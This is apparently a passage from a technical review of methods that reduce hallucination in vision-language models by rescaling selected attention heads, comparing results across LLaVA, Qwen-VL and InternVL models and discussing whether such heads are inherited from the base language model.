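For LLaVA-1.5 with scores from Vicuna, λ is 7.5. A head whose score is 0.04 above the average of its layer therefore has its output multiplied by 1.3, and one that is 0.04 below by 0.7. With captions of up to 64 tokens, CHAIR_S in percent was:

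| Model | No change | Scores from the language model | Scores from the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 13.4 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.2 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.4 | 9.8 | – |
| InternVL3-9B | 17.4 | 15.6 | – |

Scores from the language model helped in LLaVA-1.5, but most of the other differences in that column are within sampling error for 500 images. A second table in the paper shows a slight increase for Qwen2.5-VL, from 13.0 percent before to 13.2 percent after. The paper doesn't report recall or caption length with these results.

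The comparison with random factors is also a weak test, because those factors varied much more than TruthProbe's. In Choi and colleagues' experiment on POPE, TruthProbe multiplied LLaVA-1.5's heads by factors between 1 and 1.2, while the random factors ranged from 0 to 2. Using Truth Scores from an unrelated language model, at the same strength, would show whether the model family matters.

### Does a shared language model explain the stability?

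If the base language model largely determines which heads do what, training on images should change little, and two models built on the same base should use the same heads. Comparisons by Bi and colleagues and by Park, Yu and colleagues support this. LLaVA models with similar visual training but different language models had different visual heads, whereas InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, which share a base language model, had the same pointer heads despite different visual training. This explanation also fits the earlier evidence that LLaVA's hallucination heads kept much of their behavior from Vicuna.

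Heads may mostly keep their functions across related models because their weights hardly change. Choi and colleagues measured the average difference between two models' attention weights and found that it was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants, but 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

Choi and colleagues add that the weights changed most in the early layers, while 80 percent of LLaVA-1.5's top 20 truthful heads lie in layers 10 to 31. This is weak support because those layers contain 69 percent of all heads.

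The pointer heads also show that models can share heads without having exactly the same base. Models with different language models shared 75 to 85 of their top 100 heads, about as many as those with the same one, and head 10 of layer 21 ranked first in all four. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect two language models trained from independent random weights to have the same function at the same position. The two Qwen3 language models may have a common origin, for example if the developers derived one from the other. If they don't, this result counts against the explanation.

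For the same reason, a correlation near zero between families doesn't mean that they have different kinds of heads. Mistral could have a close counterpart to each of Vicuna's truthful heads at another position. Choi and colleagues used Vicuna's classifiers to score Mistral's heads, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.10 with Mistral's own. The correlation rose to 0.31 after they rotated Vicuna's classifiers to match Mistral's as closely as possible. Part of this rise may come from the method, because they fitted the rotation to the same classifiers that produced Mistral's scores. They also compared only heads at the same positions. A better test would pair heads by their behavior on one set of images, then compare the pairs on another.

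To test whether vision-language models inherit their image-reading heads from the language model they are built on, researchers could take two language models that differ only in their initial random weights and train two vision-language models from each, using different images. If the heads are inherited, models built on the same language model should share many of them, while models built on different ones should share only about as many as expected by chance, given the layers where these heads occur. Inheritance should also weaken as training on images changes the language model more. Models trained on text and images together from the start have no earlier language model to inherit from.

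### Fixed lists or a new selection for every token

A fixed list of heads takes little computation to use, and researchers can test it thoroughly before anyone relies on it. Within a model family, they may be able to start from a related model's list instead of building one from scratch. Choi and colleagues estimate that scoring heads takes 5.6 times as much computation in LLaVA-1.5 as in Vicuna, and 21.8 times as much in LLaVA-NeXT.

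Methods such as SPIN instead select heads again for every token, so they can adapt to a new question. This matters because some heads respond only in certain contexts. In Bi and colleagues' tests, for example, naming the object in the question activated heads that drawing a box around it did not. But a selection based on one token or image is noisier.

Earlier results differ on whether it is better to fix the heads or select them for each image. Kang and colleagues did better with three fixed heads than with the three best for each image. He and colleagues, however, did better by selecting heads for each image than by reusing the heads selected for a single image. No one has compared a list of heads averaged over many images with selection for every token, using the same intervention and number of heads.

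Until someone tests this, a fixed list of heads is reasonable when the model, task and form of the prompt stay the same. New photographs of everyday scenes are unlikely to require a new list, unless the original has only a few heads. A different kind of question does require a new list, especially if the ranking used attention from the last token, and so does a different kind of error.

A vision-language model built on an unrelated language model always requires a new search, because head positions don't correspond between the two language models. For a new version built on the same language model, the old list of heads is a good starting point, but the small and uneven gains in newer models are a reason to check it first. Comparing the listed heads with random heads from the same layers on a few hundred new examples should be enough to detect a large effect.
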